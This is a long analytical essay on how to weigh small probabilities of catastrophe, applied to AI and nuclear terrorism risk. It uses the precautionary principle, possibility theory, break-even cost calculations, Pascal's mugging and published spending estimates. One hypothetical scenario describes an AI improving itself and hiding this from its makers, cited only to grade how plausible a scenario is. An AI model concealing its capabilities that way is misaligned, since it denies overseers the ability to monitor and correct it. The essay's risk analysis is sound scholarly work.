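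In 2020 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni accused Nick Bostrom of reasoning like Pascal. *Response to Oren Etzioni's “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”* reprints his whole article with a critic's comments. According to Etzioni, theorists like Bostrom want people to plan for very improbable disasters "as though they were inevitable", and think the stakes are so high that estimates of likelihood don't matter. Etzioni calls this reasoning silly because it can justify almost anything. For example, he imagines an anti-Christian God who promises everlasting hell for every Christian act. He considers this God improbable, but no more so than Pascal's.

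This is a good objection to arguments from infinite costs, but it misdescribes Bostrom's view. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) used surveys in which AI researchers estimated when human-level AI would arrive. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Etzioni had complained that these surveys were Bostrom's main source of data on that question. Bostrom would have had no use for them if he thought likelihood didn't matter. He also wrote a dialogue about "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward leads to an absurd decision.

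Etzioni's charge has some basis. Bostrom has argued that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could be worth more than saving many lives today, because so many people might live in the future. But his argument multiplies a probability by a value, so the probability still matters.

Etzioni's critic replies that human-level AI arriving soon is much more likely than a car accident today or a house fire, and people prepare for those. This is a reasonable answer, but it no longer relies on bare possibility. Hansson describes the same shift in an everyday argument. One person warns a smoker that cigarettes can kill. The smoker answers that, according to the newspapers, so can eggs, meat and milk. The first person then says that smoking kills about half of smokers early, which is a claim about frequency.

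Etzioni would rather wait for warning signs, which he calls canaries. They include human-level self-driving cars, AI doctors, and a program that can tell what "it" means in a sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit into a carry-on bag because it is too large. He thought there would be ample time to prepare after one of these signs appeared. His critic answers that preparation might take many years, and that Etzioni himself expects human-level AI to be close by the time a sign appears. Language models mastered sentences like the one about the trophy within a few years of his article.

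### Limiting precaution to realistic threats

Defenders of the precautionary principle mostly accept that bare possibility isn't enough. *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (Hopster, 2021) reports that scholars of the principle all require a threat to be realistic.

One of the best-known versions comes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. It uses a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. The political philosopher John Rawls thought this rule made sense only under special conditions, and Gardiner adopts them:

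- The people deciding have little or no reliable information about probabilities.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could turn out in ways they can't accept.

Gardiner adds that the outcomes under consideration have to be realistic.

Cheap preparations for a fast takeoff meet these conditions fairly easily. A rich country can easily afford to spend a thousandth of its income on safety research, and going without the research could end very badly. It is less clear that the condition about probabilities is met. We know little about how fast a takeoff would be, but anyone who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's panel already has a probability of catastrophe to use in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

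A pause meets the conditions less well. People with fatal diseases care a great deal about what AI might do for them. A pause also doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum if a careless rival might take the lead. If the worst outcome is extinction whether or not the careful companies pause, maximin ranks pausing and continuing equally. Gardiner's principle could still support a pause that covered every serious developer, or one whose supporters could show that the rival threat isn't realistic.

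This makes it important to know when a threat is "realistic". Hopster notes that defenders of precaution often ask for less evidence when the feared catastrophe is larger. He agrees, but only for threats that have already passed a minimum threshold of plausibility. Without a threshold, anyone could justify a precaution by imagining something worse. For example, some people fear that 5G phone networks will cause enormous damage to health, but no credible science supports this, so the fear fails the threshold however large the imagined harm.

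A fast takeoff probably passes, since AI is already speeding up AI research. Losing the lead probably passes too, because several companies and countries are competing. Hopster's version of the principle also requires precautions to be proportionate to how plausible and severe the threat is, and no worse than the problem they address. So a planner facing two realistic threats that call for opposite preparations still has to judge which is more plausible.

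Hopster takes another difficulty from the philosophers J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson, which is how planners should combine a probability with doubts about its source. For example, a climate projection might give an 18% chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet starts to collapse by 2050, but the model behind it might be inadequate. Hopster thinks the puzzle has a solution. The puzzle is especially pressing for AI, because planners have to compare estimates that differ in both size and quality. It isn't obvious whether a 10% chance from a rough guess is a more realistic threat than a 1% chance from a good model.

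### Shown to be possible, or not shown to be impossible

People who call an outcome possible may mean that someone has shown it to be consistent with what we know, or only that nobody has shown it to be inconsistent. Betz drew this distinction in his work on climate prediction, including *What's the worst case?* (2010). *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz 2016) gives an example of what can go wrong without it. In 2001 the UN's climate science panel based its range for future sea level rise entirely on climate models that left out the melting of polar ice sheets. Nobody had shown that a larger rise was possible, but nobody had ruled it out. The panel now gives upper bounds as well as the model results.

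Dismissing a fast takeoff because nobody has shown that one can happen would be the same mistake. Betz also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that an outcome is possible because a model produced it. A model can show that an outcome is possible only if all of the model's assumptions are consistent with what we know. The AI Futures Project's takeoff calculation, for example, doesn't show that a takeoff could take months unless its assumptions about research speed, data and experiments can all be true together. For now, we can say only that nobody has shown a fast takeoff to be impossible.

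The rival scenario is only partly speculative. We know that a follower can overtake a leader who stops, because it has happened in many industries. But whether the follower would then lose control of its AI is as uncertain as whether the leader would. So people who dismiss loss of control as a fantasy can't use it as an argument against pausing, though they can still object that a hostile government might use its lead to dominate everyone else.

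The climate scientist Judith Curry uses Betz's distinction to grade worst cases. The least credible ones combine several extreme assumptions and don't survive attempts to refute them. A "plausible" worst case contains at most one assumption that is borderline impossible, meaning that experts dispute whether it is consistent with what we know. A scenario in which an AI improves itself a thousandfold in a weekend, needs no new hardware and hides all of this from its makers contains several doubtful assumptions, while a scenario in which AI research runs at a few times its current speed for a year contains fewer. Curry notes that counting assumptions can mislead, because some matter much more than others, and that her possibility scale doesn't translate directly into probabilities.

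A planner with a good set of scenarios can still misuse them by picking only one. Betz describes a German study that estimated the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power stations at 29.9 to 77.4 billion euros. The energy companies had set aside 38.3 billion. The economics minister said that these reserves were sufficient, which was true only towards the low end of the range. Betz points out that if the scenarios are varied enough, someone can support any recommendation by choosing the right one. Planning only for a fast takeoff, or only for a Chinese lead, would be an error of this kind.

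### Possibility as an upper limit on probability

Mathematicians have developed a theory that measures possibility on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully plausible). *Scenarios, probability and possible futures* (Ha-Duong, 2006) introduces it for long-range planners who want something between a precise forecast and a scenario with no number. They can give each future a degree of possibility and read "the possibility of X is 0.3" as "the probability of X is no more than 0.3".

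The theory also sets a lower limit on the probability of X, called necessity, which is 1 minus the possibility that X doesn't happen. Suppose that a fast takeoff in the next decade has a possibility of 0.3, and that it is fully plausible that one doesn't happen, which has a possibility of 1. The necessity of a fast takeoff is then 1 − 1, or 0, so its probability is between 0 and 0.3.

The possibility that one of several events happens is the largest of their individual possibilities, whereas the probabilities of events that can't happen together are added. If there are ten stories about how a fast takeoff could happen, only one of which can come true, and each has a probability of 3%, the total probability is 30%. If each has a possibility of 0.03, the possibility that one of them happens is still 0.03, and adding more stories with the same possibility doesn't raise it.

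To call a fast takeoff a bare possibility is to say only that its probability is somewhere between 0 and 1, which is true of any event.

An upper limit below 1 is more useful, but mostly for rejecting preparations. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on a programme that would definitely prevent a $1 trillion disaster. Ignoring any extra aversion to large losses, the programme is worth buying if the probability of the disaster is above 1%, because 1% of $1 trillion is $10 billion. If the possibility of the disaster is 0.005, its probability is at most 0.5%, and the government can turn the programme down. If the possibility is 0.3, the probability could be anywhere from zero to 30%, so the government still needs some reason to think it is above 1% before buying the programme.

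A cautious government could act on the upper limit and treat the disaster as 30% likely. But then it should do the same for the disasters that its preparations might cause. If it assigns a possibility of 0.6 to losing its lead and 0.3 to a fast takeoff, it still can't conclude that losing its lead is more likely, because the true probabilities might be 5% and 20%.

### Uncertainty as a reason for calm

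Some people make the reverse error and treat deep uncertainty as a reason not to worry. Cowen points out that when the printing press and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea what would follow. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, under which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He therefore sees extinction as one distant possibility among many and doesn't think it should impress anyone very much.

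The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but it would be strange to conclude that it was harmless.

Alexander considers three ways to make Cowen's argument work. One is that new inventions almost never kill everyone, so we should assume that AI won't. People have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and humanity has survived them all. But Alexander also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species appeared and, by his account, wiped out the one before it. These reference classes suggest risks near 0% and near 100%, and Cowen gives no reason to prefer either.

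Having many possible futures doesn't make each one unlikely. Suppose someone lists a hundred things aliens might do, such as study us, convert us or trade with us, and only one is to kill us. That doesn't make the risk 1%, because the items needn't be equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by dividing the harmless futures more finely. Possibility theory avoids this problem because adding more kinds of friendly alien leaves the possibility of hostile ones unchanged.

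The last version is that an unproven danger counts as zero. Like the AI Futures Project, Alexander cites the start of COVID-19, when some doctors took the lack of evidence that the virus spread between people as a sign that it didn't.

These replies are convincing, but Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is less so. He says we should give a statement a probability of 50% if we know nothing about it. This rule runs into the problem he has just described. If the options are that AI kills everyone or that it doesn't, each gets 50%. If we split survival into AI helping us and AI ignoring us, and treat all three outcomes as equally unknown, extinction gets a third. For similar reasons, Betz rejects the assumption that unknown options are equally likely. Alexander's actual estimate for extinction from AI was 33%, which he says he reached by thinking about the question a lot.

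Cowen, who supports alignment work and has funded some of it, also has a better argument for going ahead with AI development than the one Alexander attacks. His main reason is that the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, so a pause wouldn't preserve it. Betz similarly warns against comparing a policy with only one possible future, because we don't know what will happen without the policy either. Anyone who compares AI development with a world that otherwise stays the same is making this mistake.

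But Cowen makes predictions of his own about a future that he says nobody can foresee. He expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, thinks it could extend American dominance, and worries about what China would do with a lead. Hansson noticed the same habit in the debate about nanotechnology, where each side was fully aware of the uncertainty in the other's predictions and played down the uncertainty in its own. If Cowen were as agnostic about AI's benefits as he is about its risks, he would have no more reason to go ahead with it than to stop.

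## How small can a probability be and still justify large spending?

A homeowner can sensibly insure against a one in 3,000 chance of fire, and a government can sensibly prepare for even less likely catastrophes. How small the probability can be depends on what the preparation costs, how bad the catastrophe would be, and how much the preparation would reduce the risk.

### The break-even probability

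Suppose a catastrophe has a probability p over some period and would cause a loss L, so the expected loss is pL. A measure that costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk lowers the probability to p(1 − r), which saves prL on average. The measure is worth its cost if prL is greater than C, or in other words if

p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If a programme costs $10 billion and removes 10% of the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the break-even probability is $10 billion / (0.1 × $10 trillion), or 1%. The table changes one term at a time.

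| Programme | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Costs $10 billion, removes 10% of the risk of a $10 trillion loss | 1% |
| Same, but costs $100 billion | 10% |
| Same, but the loss is $100 trillion | 0.1% |
| Same, but removes 1% of the risk | 10% |
| Same, but removes 0.05% of the risk | 200%, so never worth buying |

A bare possibility justifies a measure only if the break-even probability is zero, which requires the measure to be free or the loss to be infinite. If a programme makes the catastrophe more likely, no probability can justify it.

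To include deaths in L, economists use the "value of a statistical life". If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. At that value, $10 trillion is equivalent to a million deaths. If a catastrophe killed all 330 million Americans, the loss would be $3,300 trillion, and the break-even probability for the first programme in the table would fall to about one in 33,000. So a large enough loss justifies acting on small probabilities, but not on arbitrarily small ones.

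The formula does not include any extra aversion to ruin, so a cautious government might fund a measure even when the probability is somewhat below the break-even point, just as homeowners pay more for insurance than their expected loss.

### Two estimates of what governments should spend

Shulman and Thornley make this kind of calculation for the United States, considering catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. Toby Ord estimates the risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war, though his AI and pandemic figures are for catastrophes that permanently destroy humanity's potential. Together, these estimates give a risk of about 17% for the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley propose measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that they would lower the decade's risk by 0.1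 percentage points.

At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so the reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They discount this by 7% a year for ten years, because standard cost-benefit analysis gives later benefits less weight. That leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

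About 80% of this benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, and the calculation gives no weight to foreigners. Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on the value of all future generations would go too far. A government that followed it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilisation, and voters would not accept that.

The case for most of the $400 billion doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of AI risk. Shulman and Thornley itemise about $320 billion, with up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance and most of the rest for pandemics. The pandemic measures would be worthwhile even if they only helped against diseases like COVID-19, which have appeared about once a century. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would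 be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures' annual cost.

The economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during COVID-19 to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones assumes in the baseline case that:

- AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, at a single moment about ten years from now.
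- Money can remove at most half of this risk.
- Spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, or a quarter of the total.
- A life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

In the model, the best amount for society to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the assumptions varied at random, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations, but zero in a third of them. Jones explains that the best amount falls to zero if the risk is only 0.1%, or if the spending is one-fifth as effective as in the baseline.

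These percentages look much too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Someone who gives up 15.8% of their income for ten years pays about 1.6 years' income. In the baseline, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. But Jones values removing the full 1% risk at about 1.2 years' income, so removing a third of it is worth only about 0.4 years' income, a quarter of the cost. In the March 2025 working paper, Jones seems to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year as a cost.

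If we count all ten years, the baseline justifies no spending, and the break-even risk is about 2.4%. But the break-even risk depends heavily on how effective we assume the spending is, so this result doesn't settle how much to spend on AI safety. If the first dollars did ten times as much good as Jones assumes, the break-even risk would be 0.24%. Jones also cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though these estimates weren't limited to the next ten years.

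### The effect of spending is often less certain than the risk

The two papers start from similar risks. Jones's baseline is 1% over ten years, and Ord's 10% over a century is also about 1% per decade. They differ much more about what money can achieve. On Jones's assumptions, $400 billion, or about 1.4% of one year's US GDP, would remove about 0.5% of the risk. Shulman and Thornley assume that the same sum would remove about 5% of it, and they think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, or 27% of the risk, is a better estimate. Part of this gap arises because Shulman and Thornley chose specific measures against several dangers, while Jones used a general formula for AI. Still, similar views about the danger can lead to very different budgets.

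To support their lower figure, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that differ in whatever we don't know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may well be, but the claim rests on their judgment rather than on measurement. Jones doesn't claim to know how effective spending would be either, and lets its effectiveness range from nothing to removing almost all of the risk that money can remove.

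It is harder to estimate r than p. Forecasters have spent years producing probabilities of AI catastrophe, but we can't tell from these whether a particular research grant or security rule would prevent one. To estimate r, we need to know how the catastrophe would happen, whether the measure would work, and whether someone else would have done it anyway. Even if no catastrophe happens, we may never learn whether the programme was the reason.

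A programme can still be worth funding when r, the share of the risk it removes, is uncertain. If it is equally likely to remove 10% of the risk or none, r averages 5%, and the break-even probability is twice what it would be if the programme were certain to remove 10%. But estimating r carefully matters as much as estimating p carefully, since the formula depends on their product.

### Why tiny estimates are rarely as tiny as they look

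Suppose an expert calculates that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a billion. Few programmes would pass the break-even test at that probability. But the expert's argument might be wrong, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

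The expert has estimated only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is unsound, and that the chance of catastrophe would then also be one in a thousand. The possibility that the argument is unsound adds one in a million to the total probability of catastrophe, while the possibility that it is sound adds only about one in a billion. Nearly all of the risk therefore comes from the chance that the expert made a mistake, and the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the expert's figure.

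One in a thousand is a low estimate of how often experts make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but they had left out the decay of one of the particles involved. The test yielded 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

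Ord and colleagues also discuss a particle accelerator at Brookhaven. Some people feared that it could create a kind of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same matter. Physicists calculated a risk of less than two in a billion per year, partly because natural collisions in space had not destroyed any known stars or planets. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, there was a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original, but the original argument had still been unsound.

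Particle physicists have given even smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No single human argument is reliable enough to support such a number. Independent arguments help, because a disaster could then happen only if all of them were wrong. Mangano and a colleague used three in their safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider.

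For AI, the possibility that an argument is wrong is mainly a problem for confident sceptics. Suppose someone has a good argument that current methods can never produce dangerous AI. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, and a 2% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is at least 0.1%, however small the risk if the argument is right. Allowing for error also lowers very high estimates. Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% falls to about 95.5% if there is a 5% chance that his reasoning is wrong and a 10% risk in that case.

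Ordinary estimates hardly change. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a risk rises from 10% to 10.001%. A forecaster who says 2% could also be wrong, but the true probability could be higher or lower, so the possibility of error gives no general reason to raise the estimate.

The formula also doesn't turn every bare possibility into a serious risk. For example, any proof that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world might contain a mistake. But Ord and colleagues argue that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Fear of dropping the pencil therefore fails Hansson's test of alternative causes. The case for an AI precaution is different only if someone can explain how AI could cause a catastrophe and why this is more likely without the precaution.

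### Losses without a limit

If the loss is infinite, the break-even probability is zero. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that some expected losses are infinite, or effectively infinite. He called this result, which rests on two assumptions, the "dismal theorem".

First, economists usually assume that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer you are. In many of their models, the harm of losing another dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

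The second is that we can't learn the probabilities of extreme events from limited data. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one degree. The chance of a result more than five degrees above average is about one in 3.5 million. But if there is a 10% chance that the standard deviation is three degrees, the chance rises to about one in 200. Uncertainty about the shape of the curve makes its tail "fat", which means that the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse.

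Under the two assumptions together, harm grows faster than probability shrinks as outcomes get worse. The expected loss then has no limit, which seems to imply that society should give up everything to avoid even a small chance of the worst outcomes.

Weitzman doesn't recommend this. He makes the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, which depends on something like the value of civilisation. With the harm function in his example, society should give up a share qV / (1 + qV) of its consumption to remove a probability q of the end of civilisation, where V is the value of civilisation per person, measured in years of consumption. If q is 0.5% and V is 1,000, the share is 83%, which is Weitzman's own figure. With the same q, the share is 33% if V is 100, roughly the value of an ordinary human life, and 98% if V is 10,000. Nobody knows which V to use, so the model gives no firm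 answer.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem holds only under very special conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines that spending $10 trillion could deflect a killer asteroid. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should pay even when the probability of impact is 10 to the power of minus one million. Nordhaus considers this absurd and suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so, just as governments put a finite value on saving a life.

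The tail also has to be fat enough to make the expected loss infinite. Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe falls were common, but extreme ones were too rare to meet this condition unless people were about twice as averse to risk as economists normally assume. This is decent evidence about wars and economic crises but weak evidence about AI, because no country in the data suffered anything like human extinction.

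Nordhaus also makes a more relevant point, which is that the dismal theorem describes how bad the future might be but doesn't include any policies. If nothing can stop the very worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect how much we spend on asteroid defence. In the break-even formula, r is zero for those asteroids. The same goes for any AI catastrophe that no available programme would make less likely.

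Nordhaus had made an earlier version of the critique in 2009. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that it is easy to get rid of the infinity, but that the result then depends on where the economist puts the limit, as the three values of V above illustrate. Weitzman also denied that the theorem would leave people worrying about an endless list of disasters. He counted only half a dozen or so serious rivals to climate change, including "runaway computer systems". Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement" as a reason to pay attention to extreme events.

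Nordhaus seems right that governments should treat even extinction as a finite loss, since otherwise they couldn't choose between two programmes that each slightly reduce the risk. Weitzman is right that this leaves a lot of room for disagreement about how large the loss is, but it matters less when the probability is tiny. If the probability q is one in a million, society should give up about 0.1% of its consumption when the loss V is 1,000, and 0.01% when V is 100.

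### Pascal's mugging

Very large finite rewards cause similar trouble, as in the thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging". *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal extra happy days in exchange for his wallet. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. That offer is worth 100 days on average, while the money in the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over.

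Unlike Pascal's wager, Pascal's mugging has no infinite rewards, so rejecting infinities doesn't help. However low a probability Pascal names, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to offset it. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger's magic with an appeal to the long-term future. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint, relying on the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday action could affect the fate of humanity.

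A common answer is that utility, the measure of how good outcomes are, is bounded. If no outcome could be worth more to Pascal than a trillion happy days, then a one in 10 quadrillion chance of the best possible outcome is worth at most a ten-thousandth of a happy day, so he can keep his wallet. But a bound also means that improvements near the limit add almost no utility. Someone who applied a low limit to deaths might see little difference between a catastrophe that kills a billion people and one that kills eight billion.

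Catastrophes still matter when utility is bounded. Hammond (2015), in *Catastrophic Risk, Rare Events, and Black Swans*, shows that if the value of money has an upper limit, there is a critical probability above which no payment can compensate for the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose catastrophe has a utility of 0, life today 90 and unlimited wealth 100. Accepting a 10% chance of catastrophe in return for unlimited wealth then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100, or 90, the same as life today. If the chance is above 10%, no amount of wealth is enough. So a person with bounded utility can ignore the mugger and still refuse to risk civilisation for the wealth that AI might bring.

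Another answer is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. This also defeats the mugger, but the threshold is arbitrary, and people can get around it by dividing a risk into parts that each fall below it. A one in 100,000 chance of disaster each year is only about one in 36 million each day, so someone who applied the threshold one day at a time would never act on the risk. Weitzman objects to the similar practice of treating small, imprecise probabilities as exactly zero.

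Hammond describes a gentler version, in which a rare event has an infinitesimal probability, smaller than any ordinary positive number. Such an event can affect a choice between two options only if they are otherwise equal, so it can never outweigh an ordinary cost. A government that put AI catastrophe in this category would take precautions against it only if they were free.

### Where estimates for AI fall

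Published estimates of AI risk are far higher than the probability in the mugger's case. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, about 12 trillion times the chance that the mugger keeps his promise. A threshold of one in a million, if that is reasonable, would not exclude any of these forecasts.

But they don't all justify large spending. The next table shows what share of the risk a programme must remove to be worth its cost. It uses Shulman and Thornley's cautious values of $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate over ten years, and counts only American deaths. The largest programme costs 1% of US GDP a year for ten years, or about $2.8 trillion.

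| Chance over ten years that everyone dies | $10 billion programme | $400 billion programme | $2.8 trillion programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (close to Ord's figure for AI) | 0.09% | 3.4% | 24% |
| 0.08% (based on the institute's expert panel) | 1.1% | 43% | Never worth it |
| 0.016% (based on the sceptics) | 5.3% | Never worth it | Never worth it |
| One in a million | Never worth it | Never worth it | Never worth it |

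The second and third rows are rough conversions. The panel's median expert gave a 2% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. The second row spreads that chance evenly, at about 0.8% per decade, and counts the death of a tenth of humanity as a tenth of the loss if everyone died. The third row spreads the sceptics' 0.12% evenly over the rest of the century and assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone.

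Even the sceptics should therefore support a $10 billion programme if they think it would remove more than about a twentieth of the risk. They should reject a $400 billion programme that only helps against AI, however well it works. Someone who accepts Ord's figure should support the $400 billion programme unless they think it would reduce the risk very little. Counting foreign lives, or using a higher value per life, would strengthen the case for all of the programmes.

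The probability that a particular programme prevents the catastrophe is pr, which is smaller than p, sometimes much smaller. At Ord's figure, the $10 billion programme needs only about a one in 120,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. A single researcher's chance might be one in a billion, which can sound like a mugging. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a topic page on a discussion site for people trying to do the most good, replies that working on such problems is not fundamentally different from voting. Many small contributions to AI safety could together noticeably reduce the risk, just as millions of votes decide an election that one vote almost never would. Handing over more wallets, however, would not make the mugger's magic any more likely.

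The table includes only government spending. A pause in AI development would also delay new medicines and economic growth, and those losses belong in C. Jones found in earlier work that if AI lengthens lives, people might reasonably accept quite large risks to develop it. Someone who thinks a 0.1% risk easily justifies $10 billion of research can therefore consistently oppose a pause.

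## How did governments estimate and prepare for nuclear terrorism?

People who want large preparations for extreme AI scenarios often point to nuclear terrorism. No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear bomb, yet governments have spent billions of dollars to prevent such an attack, and in the 2004 US presidential campaign George W. Bush and John Kerry both called nuclear terrorism the most serious threat to national security. The people who pressed governments to act usually estimated how likely an attack was, rather than arguing only that one was possible, though their estimates differed greatly.

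Most estimates are for a nuclear explosion. A "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, is probably more likely and would do much less damage, so forecasters usually treat it separately.

### Estimates from one in two to one in billions

The political scientist Graham Allison gave one of the highest estimates. In 1995 he warned that, without a determined programme of action, people should expect nuclear terrorism against American targets before the end of the decade. In a 2004 book he wrote that unless governments did much more, terrorists were "more likely than not" to explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world within ten years.

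Allison (2018), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, explains why his book included an estimate of how likely an attack was. His main argument was about long-run risk and used arithmetic from the investor Warren Buffett, who had banned his own companies from insuring against nuclear terrorism. If the chance of an attack is 10% a year, the chance of at least one attack in fifty years is 99.5%. If governments cut the yearly chance to 1%, the fifty-year chance falls to 39.5%. But referees told Allison that officials would ask how likely an attack was now, so he added his best judgment. He then bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that an attack would happen by the end of 2014, and was happy to lose.

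In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar, who had co-founded the main US programme for securing Soviet weapons, published a survey of 85 arms and security experts. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) compiles the survey's results and commentary on them. On average, the experts estimated a 29.2% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Some high answers pulled this average above the median, which was 20%. The question also covered attacks by governments, though 79% of the experts thought terrorists were more likely to carry one out.

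The experts disagreed a lot. About 62% gave an answer between 10% and 50%, and one analyst pointed out that the top of that range would justify five times as much defensive spending as the bottom. They also weren't a random sample. A Wall Street Journal columnist suspected that arms experts overstate the risk because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. The high estimates also came from overlapping groups of people. Allison was one of the 85 experts, and he later sat on a commission that reused his phrase in 2008, this time for a terrorist attack with any weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013.

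The political scientist John Mueller is at the other extreme. *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2010) lists twenty hurdles that terrorists would have to clear one after another. If they had an even chance of clearing each one, about one attempt in a million would succeed. If they had a one-in-three chance, which Mueller considers more realistic, about one in 3.5 billion would.

This figure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, not the risk per year. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) reports that published estimates differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, but it treats Mueller's figure per attempt and Allison's figure per decade as if both were annual. If terrorists made six attempts in a decade, Mueller's figure would imply about a one in 580 million chance of success, which is still more than eight orders of magnitude below Allison's.

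Multiplying twenty probabilities turns modest disagreements about each one into a huge disagreement about the result. If terrorists had an 87% chance of clearing each of the twenty hurdles, about 6% of attempts would succeed. If they had a one-in-three chance, about one attempt in 3.5 billion would. Two people could easily differ that much about a single hurdle if one thought terrorists were fairly competent and the other thought they were incompetent.

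The calculation also assumes that the hurdles are independent. Mueller concedes that they may not be entirely, but replies that even if the odds were a thousand times better, an attempt would succeed only once in 3.5 million. Correlation could improve the odds by much more than that. Suppose that one group in a hundred is exceptionally capable and has a 90% chance at every hurdle, while the others have one chance in three. The overall chance of success is then about one in 820, nearly all of it from the capable group. Most of the risk lies in the chance that the assumptions are wrong, as with the tiny probabilities that Ord and colleagues examined.

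Mueller says the true chance is nowhere near 1%, or even one in a thousand, but he doesn't insist on the figure of one in 3.5 billion.

### Bunn's model

In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006), Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, sets out the assumptions behind an estimate of the risk. He assumes that two groups are willing and able to carry out an attack, and that each has a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in a given year. He distinguishes four kinds of attempt, whose chances of getting past the first stage range from 5% to 30% and average 20%. Two later stages have chances of success of 40% and 70%. He puts the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, including some of the economic and political damage that would follow.

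| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 2 × 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Chance that an attempt ends in an explosion | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 5.6% |
| Chance of an explosion in a year | 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 | 3.4% |
| Chance of an explosion in ten years | 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 | 29% |
| Expected loss over ten years | 0.292 × $4 trillion | $1.17 trillion |

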